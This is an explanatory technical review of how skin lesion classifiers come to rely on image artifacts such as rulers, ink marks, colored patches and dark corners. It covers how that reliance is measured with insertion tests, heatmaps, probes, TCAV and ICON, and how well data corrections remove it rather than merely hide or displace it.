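# Verifying that shortcut corrections in skin lesion classifiers remove reliance rather than hide it

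## What artifacts do skin lesion classifiers rely on?

Skin lesion classifiers are computer programs that use a photograph of a mole or other spot on the skin to estimate whether the spot is cancerous. Most current ones are neural networks trained on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses. Their main target is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, which surgery can usually cure if it is found early. The programs do well on test images, and according to the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the leading algorithms were consistently outperforming clinicians in comparison studies by 2018.

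Skin lesion classifiers owe part of their success to artifacts, which are things in the photographs that are not part of the lesion, such as rulers, ink marks and colored patches. A classifier that uses artifacts can score well on test images from the same source and then fail on a patient whose photograph contains a misleading one. Developers have several ways of correcting such a classifier, but it is hard to know whether a correction worked, because the measurement that exposed the problem can improve while the classifier still uses the artifact.

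### Dermoscopy and the ISIC Archive

Most of the research uses dermoscopic images. Dermoscopy eliminates the reflection from the surface of the skin so that deeper layers become visible. The doctor usually presses a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with a light, against the skin and takes the photograph through it.

The images come largely from the ISIC Archive, which collects them from clinics around the world. ISIC puts the number of public images at over 500,000. According to *IMA++* (2025), a paper on lesion outlines drawn by several annotators, the archive held over 1.2 million images in total, and more than 120,000 of the public ones were dermoscopic. ISIC has run yearly competitions since 2016, and researchers still train and test models on the competition image sets, such as ISIC 2018 and ISIC 2019. A quirk in one of these sets can therefore affect many models.

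### From image to diagnosis

A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers giving the color of each pixel. VGG16, an older design that is still common in this field, takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through a series of layers. The convolutional layers slide small filters across the grid and record how strongly each region matches each filter. Pooling layers between them shrink the result. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and they are the input to the next layer. Activations in early layers tend to respond to edges and colors, while those in later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

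The last layer produces one score per diagnosis, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two diagnoses the formula is

P(malignant) = exp(z_m) / (exp(z_m) + exp(z_b)),

where z_m and z_b are the logits for malignant and benign. If z_m is 1 and z_b is 2, the probability of malignancy is about 0.27. The prediction depends on a threshold that the developer chooses. At a threshold of 0.4, this lesion would count as benign.

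Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the classifier's filters to raise the probability of the correct diagnosis. This procedure does not distinguish the pixels of the lesion from those of a ruler beside it, so the classifier can learn to use any feature that helps predict the label in the training images. Such a feature is a shortcut if it does not predict the label reliably in other images.

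### Seven artifacts and how they come to predict the label

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, went through 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a teaching atlas by hand and noted the presence of seven artifacts:

- dark corners
- hair
- the borders of the gel that doctors put between lens and skin
- bubbles in that gel
- rulers
- ink markings or stains
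- patches applied to the skin

Several of these have an ordinary clinical explanation. Dermatologists use ink to mark a lesion's location, often before a biopsy, and rulers to show its size. They are more likely to do both when a lesion looks worrying. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) consider it highly unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to stop, and say that stopping could harm the dermatologists' own performance. Dark corners appear because the lens is round and the photograph is rectangular. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) explain that a doctor can often zoom in until the corners disappear, but not if the lesion is too large to fit in the frame. In the ISIC images they worked with, dark corners were more common among melanomas than among other lesions.

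The clearest case is the colored patch, an elliptical color calibration chart that appears at the edge of some photographs. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 21,804 images from the ISIC Archive, of which 19,298 were benign and 2,506 malignant. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. In this collection, the rule "if there is a patch, the lesion is benign" is always correct, and it identifies almost half of the benign images without using any information about the lesion. The rule is unreliable outside the collection because a clinic can also photograph a melanoma next to a calibration chart.

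In the smaller ISIC set that Bissoto and colleagues annotated, each of the seven artifacts correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. They offer two explanations for why networks still seem to benefit from the background. Networks might combine many weak cues, or they might use differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see. Bissoto and colleagues consider the second more likely, and it has some support from work cited by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, in which networks easily distinguished camera models. A list of visible artifacts is therefore unlikely to include every shortcut.

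Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, published masks of visible artifacts for the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019. A mask is a black-and-white image that marks which pixels of the original belong to an artifact. They found dark corners in 9,187 images, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621. Annotators drew the ink and dark-corner masks by hand, while a neural network produced the hair and ruler masks, with manual correction where needed. The collection has no separate masks for colored patches.

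### Evidence that classifiers use them

An artifact can predict the label without a given classifier using it. The most direct test is to change the artifact, leave the lesion alone and see how the output changes. Nauta and colleagues did this with a VGG16 classifier trained on the dataset that contains many colored patches. They pasted patches into test images of malignant lesions and kept the 361 images in which the patch didn't overlap the lesion. The classifier detected 88.6% of these lesions before the patches were added and 19.1% afterward. They also replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin. This moved the prediction toward malignant for 99.7% of the images, but only 21.1% were then classified as malignant. So the classifier could usually recognize a benign lesion without a patch, but adding a patch to an image of a malignant lesion usually made the classifier miss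 it.

An earlier study of surgical ink suggests that real objects have the same effect as digitally pasted ones. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. In 2018 they photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), each with and without violet surgical ink on the skin beside it. Adding ink reduced the share of benign moles that the network correctly cleared from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising false alarms from 17 to 58. The network caught all 23 melanomas with ink and 22 without it, so a test that counted only missed cancers would have shown a slight improvement with ink.

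Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink had been more common around melanomas in the training images, but outsiders cannot check this because the training data are proprietary. When the team cropped the marked images down to the lesion, the network classified 97.2% of the moles as benign. This was better than its result on the unmarked photographs, so cropping changed something besides the ink. It may have removed other distractions or made the lesion larger in the frame. The same group reported a similar problem with rulers in 2021.

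A different kind of experiment removes the lesion instead of the artifact. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ISIC images after removing progressively more of the medically useful content. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a black box, and finally enlarged the box to about 70% of the image so that it no longer revealed the lesion's size. The 2020 follow-up study repeated these experiments after replacing everything around the lesion with a neutral background, the average of the training images.

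The results below are AUC values, in percent. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives 50.

| What the networks received | Original background | Neutral background |
|---|---|---|
| Intact lesion | 86.3 | 81.5 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Black box over the lesion | 77.1 | 67.0 |
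| Black box over about 70% of the image | 71.1 | 59.8 |

The networks still reached an AUC of 71.1 with most of the image gone. Bissoto and colleagues cite an AUC of 67 for 157 German dermatologists who judged 100 intact images. The comparison is loose because the images were different, but a network that has no lesion to examine should not come close to that score. The AUC fell to 59.8 without the original background, so much of the information was in the skin and objects around the lesion. The remaining 59.8 might partly reflect lesion size, because the largest lesions needed a larger box.

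The networks trained on blacked-out images could learn only from the lesion's surroundings. Their success shows that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis, but not that a network with access to the lesion would use it. Some of that information could be legitimate, since the skin around a lesion may be medically relevant.

Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) take the same idea further in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, but their experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. They cut 20-by-20-pixel squares from the four corners and the center of each image and trained networks on the squares alone. On DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 dermoscopic images, all four network designs scored about 93.4% on all four corners, compared with 94 to 95% on the full images. On ISIC 2017, VGG16 scored slightly higher with the squares (80.5%)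 than with the full images (79.8%).

The networks probably scored the same on different corners because they always gave the more common answer, since different networks are unlikely to extract exactly the same amount of information from different corners. If 93.4% of the test images show no cancer, a network that never reports cancer is right 93.4% of the time. The ISIC 2018 results also suggest this explanation. Okonoda and colleagues describe the classes there as balanced and report about 63% accuracy on the squares, but the networks detected only between 2% and 8% of the cancers. With equal numbers of benign and malignant test images, a network that misses at least 92% of the cancers cannot be right more than 54% of the time, so the test images were not balanced. On a balanced version of ISIC 2019, most results were close to chance. Okonoda and colleagues also report accuracies above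 90% for many of the squares when DermaMNIST had 458 images per class, which would be much more impressive if the test images were balanced. The blackout results do not have this weakness, because a network cannot raise its AUC by always giving the common answer.

These experiments all used networks built for image classification, but large multimodal models, which take text and images and answer in text, can have the same problem. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. They generated images of skin without lesions, added four purple dots at random positions to imitate a dermatologist's ink, and measured the change in the log-probability of the word "malignant". When the prompt contained no example patient images with diagnoses, the dots made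 "malignant" more likely on both light and dark skin. When it contained 16 examples, the effect persisted on dark skin but faded on light skin.

The model's weights were the same in both conditions, but its use of the ink depended on the prompt and on the patient's skin, so a test with one prompt and one skin type could easily have missed it. The experiment covers only one small model, and commercial models may behave differently.

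### Reliance, removal, hiding and displacement

These experiments suggest a definition. Reliance is the degree to which changing the artifact alone, with the lesion unchanged, changes the model's output. For a single image,

reliance = P(malignant, with artifact) − P(malignant, without artifact),

and the average over many images describes the model. For the patches in Nauta and colleagues' malignant images, the average was roughly −0.4. The sign gives the direction: their patches pushed the output toward benign, whereas Winkler and colleagues' ink pushed it toward melanoma.

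A classifier relies on an artifact, in this sense, only if the artifact affects its diagnosis. Its activations may encode the presence of a ruler in the picture without the ruler affecting the diagnosis. Reliance also differs from an audit signal, which is any measurement that people take as evidence of reliance. Common audit signals are heatmaps of the pixels that seem to matter most, scores for a concept inside the network, and the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that looks for the artifact in the activations.

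A correction is any change to the data, training or network meant to end reliance on an artifact. If a developer corrects a classifier for colored patches and the audit signal falls, one of three things may have happened. In removal, the signal falls because the classifier relies less on the patches. In hiding, the signal falls even though the classifier still relies on them as much as before. In displacement, the classifier relies less on the patches but more on another non-lesion feature.

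The numbers in this table are invented. The second column gives the share of a heatmap's total importance that lies on the patch, and the other two give the average change in P(malignant) after someone adds an artifact to the image.

| State of the classifier | Heatmap share on the patch | Effect of adding a patch | Effect of adding a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 40% | −0.40 | +0.05 |
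| After removal | 5% | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| After hiding | 5% | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| After displacement | 5% | −0.02 | +0.30 |

An auditor who looks only at the heatmap for the patch gets 5% in all three cases and would approve all three classifiers. Adding a patch to the test images exposes the classifier that hides its reliance, but the one whose reliance moved to rulers still passes. The auditor would have to think of testing rulers too, and if the reliance had moved to something like the camera model, there might be no object to add or erase. Real corrections can also mix these outcomes. If the effect of a patch fell only to −0.20 while the effect of a ruler rose to +0.15, half of the old reliance would remain despite a clean heatmap, and the classifier would now rely on rulers as well.

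## How is reliance on an artifact measured?

An auditor can measure reliance by changing the images and recording any change in the diagnosis, or by examining the network's gradients and activations. Tests that change the images closely follow the definition of reliance, but they need a realistic way to add or erase the artifact. Internal measures don't need to edit the images, but many of them respond to things other than reliance.

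### The insertion test

The insertion test takes images without the artifact, adds the artifact to each one and compares the classifier's outputs before and after. An auditor can also run it in reverse by erasing the artifact. One way to express the result is the flip rate:

flip rate = images whose diagnosis changes / images tested.

Another is the mean logit change. Let L(x) = z_m(x) − z_b(x) be the malignant logit minus the benign one, and let x and x′ be the same image without and with the artifact. For N images,

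mean logit change = (1/N) Σ [L(x′) − L(x)].

The flip rate has a clear clinical meaning, but it depends on the decision threshold and misses any change that does not cross it. The logit change does not depend on a threshold, and it is easier to compare across images than a change in probability, because the same logit change moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. If an artifact lowers L by 2, a lesion with a 0.50 probability of malignancy drops to 0.12, while one at 0.98 drops only to 0.87.

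Flip rates also depend on which images are in the denominator. Nauta and colleagues report that pasted patches flipped 69.5% of the malignant lesions that their classifier had initially detected. Their detection rates imply that the classifier found about 320 of the 361 lesions without patches and 69 with them. The difference of 251 is 69.5% of all 361 lesions, but 78% of the 320 initially detected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" that counts only images that could flip, meaning those the model did not already assign to the class associated with the artifact. They treat a model as reliant above 0.85 and as normal below 0.1, so a score of 0.78 would fall in between.

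An average can hide effects that point in opposite directions. If a ruler raises the probability of malignancy by 0.2 in half the images and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the mean change is zero. Nauta and colleagues therefore also calculate the mean absolute change,

(1/N) Σ |P(malignant | x′) − P(malignant | x)|,

and report separately how many images moved in each direction.

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) show in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* why an insertion test needs a comparison. They added rulers, black frames and red circles to 884 skin images and measured by how many percentage points the output of a DenseNet121 network changed.

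| Added object | Average change, malignant lesions | Average change, benign lesions | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.8 | 32.0 | 63.7 |
| Ruler | 2.2 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 2.3 | 1.5 | 15.5 |

Black frames raised the number of benign lesions classified as malignant from 31 to 228, a flip rate of 22%. The ruler result is harder to interpret. Red circles do not naturally occur in the ISIC Archive, so the network could not have learned to associate them with a diagnosis, yet they changed the output about as much as rulers did. The average ruler effect may therefore be only the effect of any unfamiliar object. Even so, a ruler moved the output by 22 points in at least one image, which an auditor who read only the average would miss.

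Pasted objects may also affect predictions through unnatural edges or lighting, or by covering part of the lesion. Some of the red circles landed on lesions, so part of their effect could come from what they hid. Nauta and colleagues left out images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, although including them made no significant difference. They also tested filling the same area with artificial skin instead of a patch. This did not produce the same large drops in probability, so the drops came from the patch itself and not from hiding the skin beneath it.

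That control does not show that the classifier would react the same way to a real patch on a malignant lesion. The training data contained no such combination, and a network's output can be erratic on images unlike its training images. Photographing the same lesion with and without a real object, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink, is more convincing, but the patient has to be present. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used those photographs, along with copies of the unmarked ones with rulers added digitally.

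Erasing an artifact has side effects too. When Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over random areas of images that had no patch, the share of malignant lesions the classifier detected fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. In many of the images with a large drop, the artificial skin covered part of the lesion. Hair, gel bubbles and some rulers are even harder to erase cleanly, because they often lie across the lesion.

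### Accuracy by group and reversed test sets

An auditor who cannot edit images convincingly can sort them instead. The inputs are the diagnosis and a note of whether each image contains the artifact. This gives four groups, and for each one

group accuracy = correctly classified images in the group / all images in the group.

If a classifier uses patches as a sign of benign lesions, it should do well on benign lesions with patches and badly on malignant lesions with patches. The ISIC patch data can't be used to test performance on malignant lesions with patches, because none of the malignant images has a patch. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) therefore uses only three groups: malignant, benign with a patch, and benign without one.

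The groups may also differ in ways other than the artifact. Nauta and colleagues erased the patches from benign images, but their classifier still performed differently on these images than on benign images that never had patches. They suggest that patches may be more common beside lesions that are obviously benign. A performance gap between the groups can therefore reflect differences in lesion difficulty as well as reliance on the artifact.

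A reversed test set makes the effect of reliance easier to see. Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets", in which the artifacts go with one diagnosis in training and the opposite diagnosis in testing. A network that relies on artifacts should have a much lower AUC on the reversed images than on ordinary ones. Without any correction, an Inceptionv4 network had an AUC of 52.6 on the trap test and 78.5 on dermoscopic images from a teaching atlas. A smaller network, ResNet18, had AUCs of 44.7 and 72.2. An AUC below 50 means that the network usually scored a benign image higher for malignancy than a malignant one, as one would expect if artifacts affected the score more than the lesion did.

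The low AUC does not show which of the seven artifacts caused it. The trap training set also exaggerates the correlations, so the result shows what a network can learn from such data rather than how much a network trained on ordinary ISIC images relies on artifacts. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) adds a bias level between 0 and 1, which sets the probability that the trap procedure, rather than chance, assigns an image to a set. This allows mild and severe bias to be compared, but *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) points out that changing the level also changes which images are in each set, so some of the difference between levels may come from the images themselves.

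### Attribution share

The best-known internal measure starts with a heatmap, which assigns an importance R_i to every pixel i. The simplest kind uses the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixel, meaning how fast the logit changes when the pixel changes slightly. Given a mask of the artifact,

attribution share = Σ |R_i| over artifact pixels / Σ |R_i| over all pixels.

The artifact's share of the total importance can fall even if the artifact's own importance doesn't change. Suppose the patch has 4 units of importance and the rest of the image has 6, so the patch's share is 40%. If a correction raises the importance of the rest to 76 units and leaves the patch at 4, the patch's share falls to 5%.

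A heatmap can also highlight an artifact for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a method for creating training images using heatmaps, reports that the heatmap technique Grad-CAM++ consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of images from HAM10000, a common dermoscopic dataset. It attributes this to the technique's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. The *CAMEO* method excludes the ruler zone from the masks it derives from the heatmaps. This keeps the ruler out of the new images but does not show whether the classifier used it, which an insertion test could do.

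Some artifacts cannot be masked because they have no specific location. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objects such as rulers from slight shifts in color or brightness between scanners. Such a shift affects every pixel, including those of the lesion, so its attribution share has no useful meaning.

### Probes, and the difference between encoding and use

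The auditor trains a linear probe to detect the artifact from a layer's activations, then measures the probe's accuracy on new images. The accuracy shows how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts whether the artifact is present.

It does not show whether the network uses the artifact. Imagine a final layer with two activations: a₁ measures how irregular the lesion's border is, and a₂ is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 otherwise. The malignant logit is

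z_m = 3a₁ + w·a₂.

Adding a ruler has no effect on the logit if w is 0 and raises it by 2 if w is 2. A probe can read a₂ with 100% accuracy in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't indicate whether the network relies on rulers. A correction that changed w from 2 to 0 would remove the reliance without changing the probe's accuracy. A probe could also do poorly on a network that relies on rulers, if the network encodes them in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

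High probe accuracy is unsurprising because artifacts are easy to detect. Bissoto and colleagues trained separate networks to recognize each of their seven artifacts in ISIC images and got AUC values between 85.3 and 98.2. For patches, the AUC was still 97.9 with 90% of the pixels covered. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites language research by Elazar and colleagues in which deleting a property from a network's activations often left the network's predictions unchanged, even though a probe could detect the property beforehand.

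A probe can also detect a different feature from the one it was trained to detect. If nearly every melanoma in the audit images has a ruler, a probe can predict rulers fairly well from the network's evidence for melanoma.

### Sensitivity to a concept direction

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) are meant to measure whether a classifier uses an artifact, not only whether it encodes it. A CAV is a unit vector v in the space of a layer's activations. Researchers estimate it from example images with and without the artifact. Projecting an image's activations onto v gives what Pahde and colleagues call a bias score, which, like a probe, measures the artifact's presence rather than its use. The score helps them find images that contain the artifact.

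To measure influence, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) combines the direction with a gradient. If a(x) is the layer's activations for image x,

sensitivity S(x) = lim (ε→0) [z_m(a(x) + εv) − z_m(a(x))] / ε = ∇z_m(a(x)) · v.

This quantity measures how fast the malignant logit rises as the activations move slightly toward "more artifact". In the ruler example, with v = (0, 1), it equals w, so it distinguishes the two networks that the probe could not tell apart.

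The TCAV score (short for testing with CAVs) summarizes this for a whole class:

TCAV = images of the class with S(x) > 0 / all images of the class.

Auditors usually compare the score with scores for random directions to see whether it could be due to chance. A score of 0 means that moving toward the artifact never raises the logit, not that the artifact has no effect. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), a network that ignores the artifact should score about 0.5, since only noise then determines whether the logit rises or falls.

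TCAV discards the size of the effect, as *Best of both worlds* (2021) notes. A negligible sensitivity of +0.001 in 95 of 100 images gives a score of 0.95, whereas a sensitivity of +2 in 60 images and −2 in the other 40 gives only 0.60. The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes. If a patch has pushed the logit to a plateau, the gradient can be zero even though erasing the whole patch would change the diagnosis. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes moving the activations by a larger step and recording the change in output, which can detect some effects that the gradient misses.

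All of these scores depend on estimating the direction correctly. Suppose that rulers tend to accompany irregular borders in the example images, and the estimated direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A network with w = 0 then has a sensitivity of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, even though it ignores rulers. In experiments, *Navigating Neural Space* found that directions from the widely used classifier-based method could produce arbitrary TCAV scores. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that directions for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers.

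### Explanations and artifacts that nobody suspected

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such explanations reveal reliance on an artifact when it is already known which networks rely on it. They added one of three artifacts (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of a single class, using hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They confirmed with the spurious score that some networks relied on the artifact and others did not, then compared four heatmap methods, TCAV, and a ranking of the most influential training images.

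For the hospital tag on hand radiographs, they scored each heatmap's similarity to an ideal one that placed all the importance on the tag. A score of 1 means the two heatmaps are identical, and the team regards 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, for networks that relied on the tag, and from 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that did not. The heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the network did not use it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of reliance. TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur.

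The results were worse when the auditor did not know what to look for. A heatmap of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag, and TCAV can only score the concepts it is given. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who were not warned about possible artifacts gave the reliant classifier a median rating of 3 with any of the three types of explanation, and 4 with none. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

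The study did not include skin images, and the methods date from 2021 or earlier. But insertion tests also require researchers to name an artifact before testing for it, and newer methods have only partly overcome this limitation.

### ICON

Rane and colleagues published one of these newer methods, ICON, in August 2026. A probe scores each artifact separately. ICON considers all the listed artifacts and the diagnosis together, and divides among them the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much the activations differ from image to image. It works as follows:

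1. Put the artifact labels and diagnoses of the audit images in one table and the layer's activations in another. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find a weighted mixture of the labels and a weighted mixture of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. Subtract from each table what its own mixture accounts for, and repeat with the remainder until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total association between the tables. This technique is called partial least squares.
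3. For each activation mixture hᵢ, rank the labels by their weight in the matching label mixture. Predict hᵢ from the labels, adding them one at a time in that order. Credit each label k only with the additional variance it explains, ΔSSᵢₖ.
4. Add up the credit over all mixtures: share of k = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H). Here γᵢ describes how strongly hᵢ contributes to each activation, and Var(H) is the layer's total variance.
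5. Report the rest as unexplained, so that all the shares add up to 1.

The third step protects against false alarms. Suppose the diagnosis explains 60% of the variance of some mixture, and an artifact that the network ignores has a correlation of 0.94 with the diagnosis. On its own, the artifact would appear to explain 53%. Once the diagnosis is in the prediction, the artifact adds nothing. The same step could hide real reliance. If a network does use the artifact, but the diagnosis ranks higher and the two almost always occur together, the step attributes most of the explained variance to the diagnosis. Using audit images in which the two often occur separately reduces this risk.

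To test ICON, Rane and colleagues used the ISIC 2019 images, leaving out 795 that already showed a microscope lens. They inserted an artificial lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained one VGG-16 network at each level. They audited all ten networks on the same 2,459 test images, with lenses in 10% of the melanomas. ICON's share for the lens at the logits rose from about 0 in the network trained without lenses to 43%.

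This 43% is a share of the variance that the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses together explained, not of the total variance. In the network trained with 40% lenses, about 42% of the variance at the logits was unexplained. If the figure was similar for the network with the highest share, the lens accounted for about a quarter of the total variance.

Rane and colleagues also measured behavior by comparing each network's balanced accuracy on test images with and without the inserted lenses. The advantage from the lenses grew from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. This understates the effect on melanoma, because balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for all the diagnoses, and only melanoma images received lenses. With eight or nine diagnoses, a 7-point difference means that the network's melanoma detection rate was roughly 60 percentage points lower without the lenses.

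A second experiment tested for false alarms. The team took the network trained without lenses and audited it on image sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, but the linear probe's score rose to as much as 12%, even though the network was the same throughout. Two CAV-based scores stayed high and fluctuated. For a timestamp that no network had seen in training, ICON again stayed below 1%, while the classic CAV score varied from 0.5% to 11% across image sets.

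Rane and colleagues assume the correct answer in these tests is zero because the network had no chance to learn the artifact. But an unfamiliar object can still affect the output a little, as the red circles did, so an insertion test would have been a useful check on this assumption.

The comparison between layers also shows the difference between encoding and use. The lens was visible in the early layers of both the network trained without lenses and the one trained with 40%, so a probe on an early layer would have found it in either. It faded from the later layers of the first network but persisted to the logits of the second.

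In simulations where the true shares were known, ICON had the lowest error in two hidden layers, at 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. At the logit, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. Because ICON measures only associations, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

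The networks audited in the skin experiment had either learned a shortcut or never encountered it. None had been corrected, so it is unknown whether ICON would still detect a lens after an attempt to suppress it. Like a probe, ICON assumes that the activations encode an artifact linearly. If a correction left the lens encoded nonlinearly, its influence would be counted in the unexplained share, which was already about 80% or more in every hidden layer the team examined.

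## Does adding or removing artifacts in the training images work?

A classifier learns to use an artifact because the artifact predicts the diagnosis in its training images, so the most direct correction is to change those images. Developers can paste the artifact onto images of every class, erase it, drop the images that contain it, or generate new images in which it appears with the other diagnosis. In most tests, these corrections reduced the classifier's reliance on the artifact but did not eliminate it, and some may have introduced a new cue.

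### Pasting artifacts onto every class

Suppose a training set has 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign images, and half of the benign ones contain a colored patch. The table shows how pasting more patches changes the correlation between patches and malignancy. The correlation is 0 if patches are equally common in both classes, and −1 if every benign image has one and no malignant image does. An image that receives a second patch still counts once.

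| Patches pasted onto | Malignant images with a patch | Benign images with a patch | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images | 0 | 500 | −0.58 |
| A random half of all images | 500 | 750 | −0.26 |
| All images | 1,000 | 1,000 | None, since every image has a patch |
| 500 malignant images only | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Adding patches to a random half of the training images halves the difference in how often they appear in each class, from 50 percentage points to 25. Removing the difference this way requires adding patches to every image, which leaves no training images without one. Adding patches only to malignant images avoids that problem, but the developer must know how many benign images already have one.

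The counts also group pasted and real patches together. If the network can tell them apart, it can keep using the real ones, which still appear only in benign images.

In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) tested randomly pasting black frames (their term for dark corners and similar borders) and rulers onto training images. In a sample of about 4,000 ISIC images, they found frames in 26% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. They added an artifact to each training image with a fixed probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They used six frame templates for training and five others for testing, and copied the rulers from real photographs. After training, they ran an insertion test on roughly 7,500 images.

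The table shows the flip rate without pasting and the lowest flip rate among the four settings. The F1 score combines missed cancers and false alarms into one number, and its best possible value is 100.

| Network | Artifact | Flip rate without pasting | Lowest flip rate with pasting | F1 without pasting | F1 at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Frame | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2 | 88.2 |
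| EfficientNet-B2 | Frame | 6.7% | 2.5% | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| Vision Transformer | Frame | 66.6% | 1.2% | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| DenseNet121 | Ruler | 1.9% | 1.0% | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Ruler | 2.3% | 1.2% | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Vision Transformer | Ruler | 2.5% | 0.4% | 88.9 | 78.8 |

Pasting frames worked very well for two of the three networks. The ruler results are less convincing. The Vision Transformer lost 10 points of F1, and at the 75% setting its flip rate rose to 3.9%. Choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results also makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

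Rulers were more common in the malignant images of the annotated sample (29%) than in the benign ones (21%), yet before the correction, most of the predictions that changed when rulers were pasted in shifted toward benign. Either the sample did not reflect the training data, or pasted rulers do not affect a network the way real ones do.

### Pasted corners and real corners

Pewton and colleagues tested pasted artifacts against real ones. They trained three copies of a network on 5,512 images that originally had no dark corners. One copy saw the images unchanged, another saw them with hard-edged black corners, and the third saw corners that faded gradually into the skin, as real ones do. All three then classified images with real dark corners. These are the results for the 846 images with the largest corners, half of them melanomas:

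| Corners in the training images | Melanomas detected | Other lesions cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 58 |
| Hard-edged | 96% | 13% | 62 |
| Soft-edged | 39% | 80% | 63 |

The first network classified almost every image as melanoma. Its training images had no dark corners, so it could not have learned this from a correlation in them. It may have treated the black corners like the dark color of many melanomas.

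Adding hard-edged corners to the training images barely helped with real corners. Adding soft-edged corners greatly reduced false alarms, but the network then missed 61% of the melanomas. Its AUC was only 5 points higher than the first network's, so it had mostly shifted toward classifying lesions as benign and was only slightly better at telling them apart. A developer who looked only at false alarms would have overestimated the improvement.

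### Erasing artifacts

Inpainting fills a marked area of an image with plausible content. Nauta and colleagues used it to correct their patch-reliant classifier in 2021:

1. They took masks of the colored patches and enlarged them slightly, because leftover colored pixels could lead the inpainting network to redraw the patch.
2. They trained the inpainting network only on images without patches, so that it learned to produce skin.
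3. They replaced every patch in the training images with artificial skin and trained a new classifier of the same design.

They then compared the two classifiers. The last two rows use test images that never had patches.

| Test | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions detected before pasting a patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same lesions detected after pasting a patch | 19.1% | 51.2% |
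| Benign images that became "malignant" after erasing the patch | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Malignant lesions detected in images without patches | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| The same lesions detected after inpainting a random area | 87.0% | 79.3% |

The insertion and erasure tests gave conflicting results. Erasing a patch hardly affected the retrained classifier, which suggests that the correction worked. But pasting in a patch still made it miss roughly 40% of the malignant lesions it had detected without one, compared with 78% for the original classifier.

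Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier's predictions were unreliable because its training data contained nothing like the patches. Erasing patches removes the evidence that they go with benign lesions, but it doesn't give the classifier examples of melanomas with patches, which could teach it to ignore them. Even if they are right, this is still reliance, because the patch changes the diagnosis.

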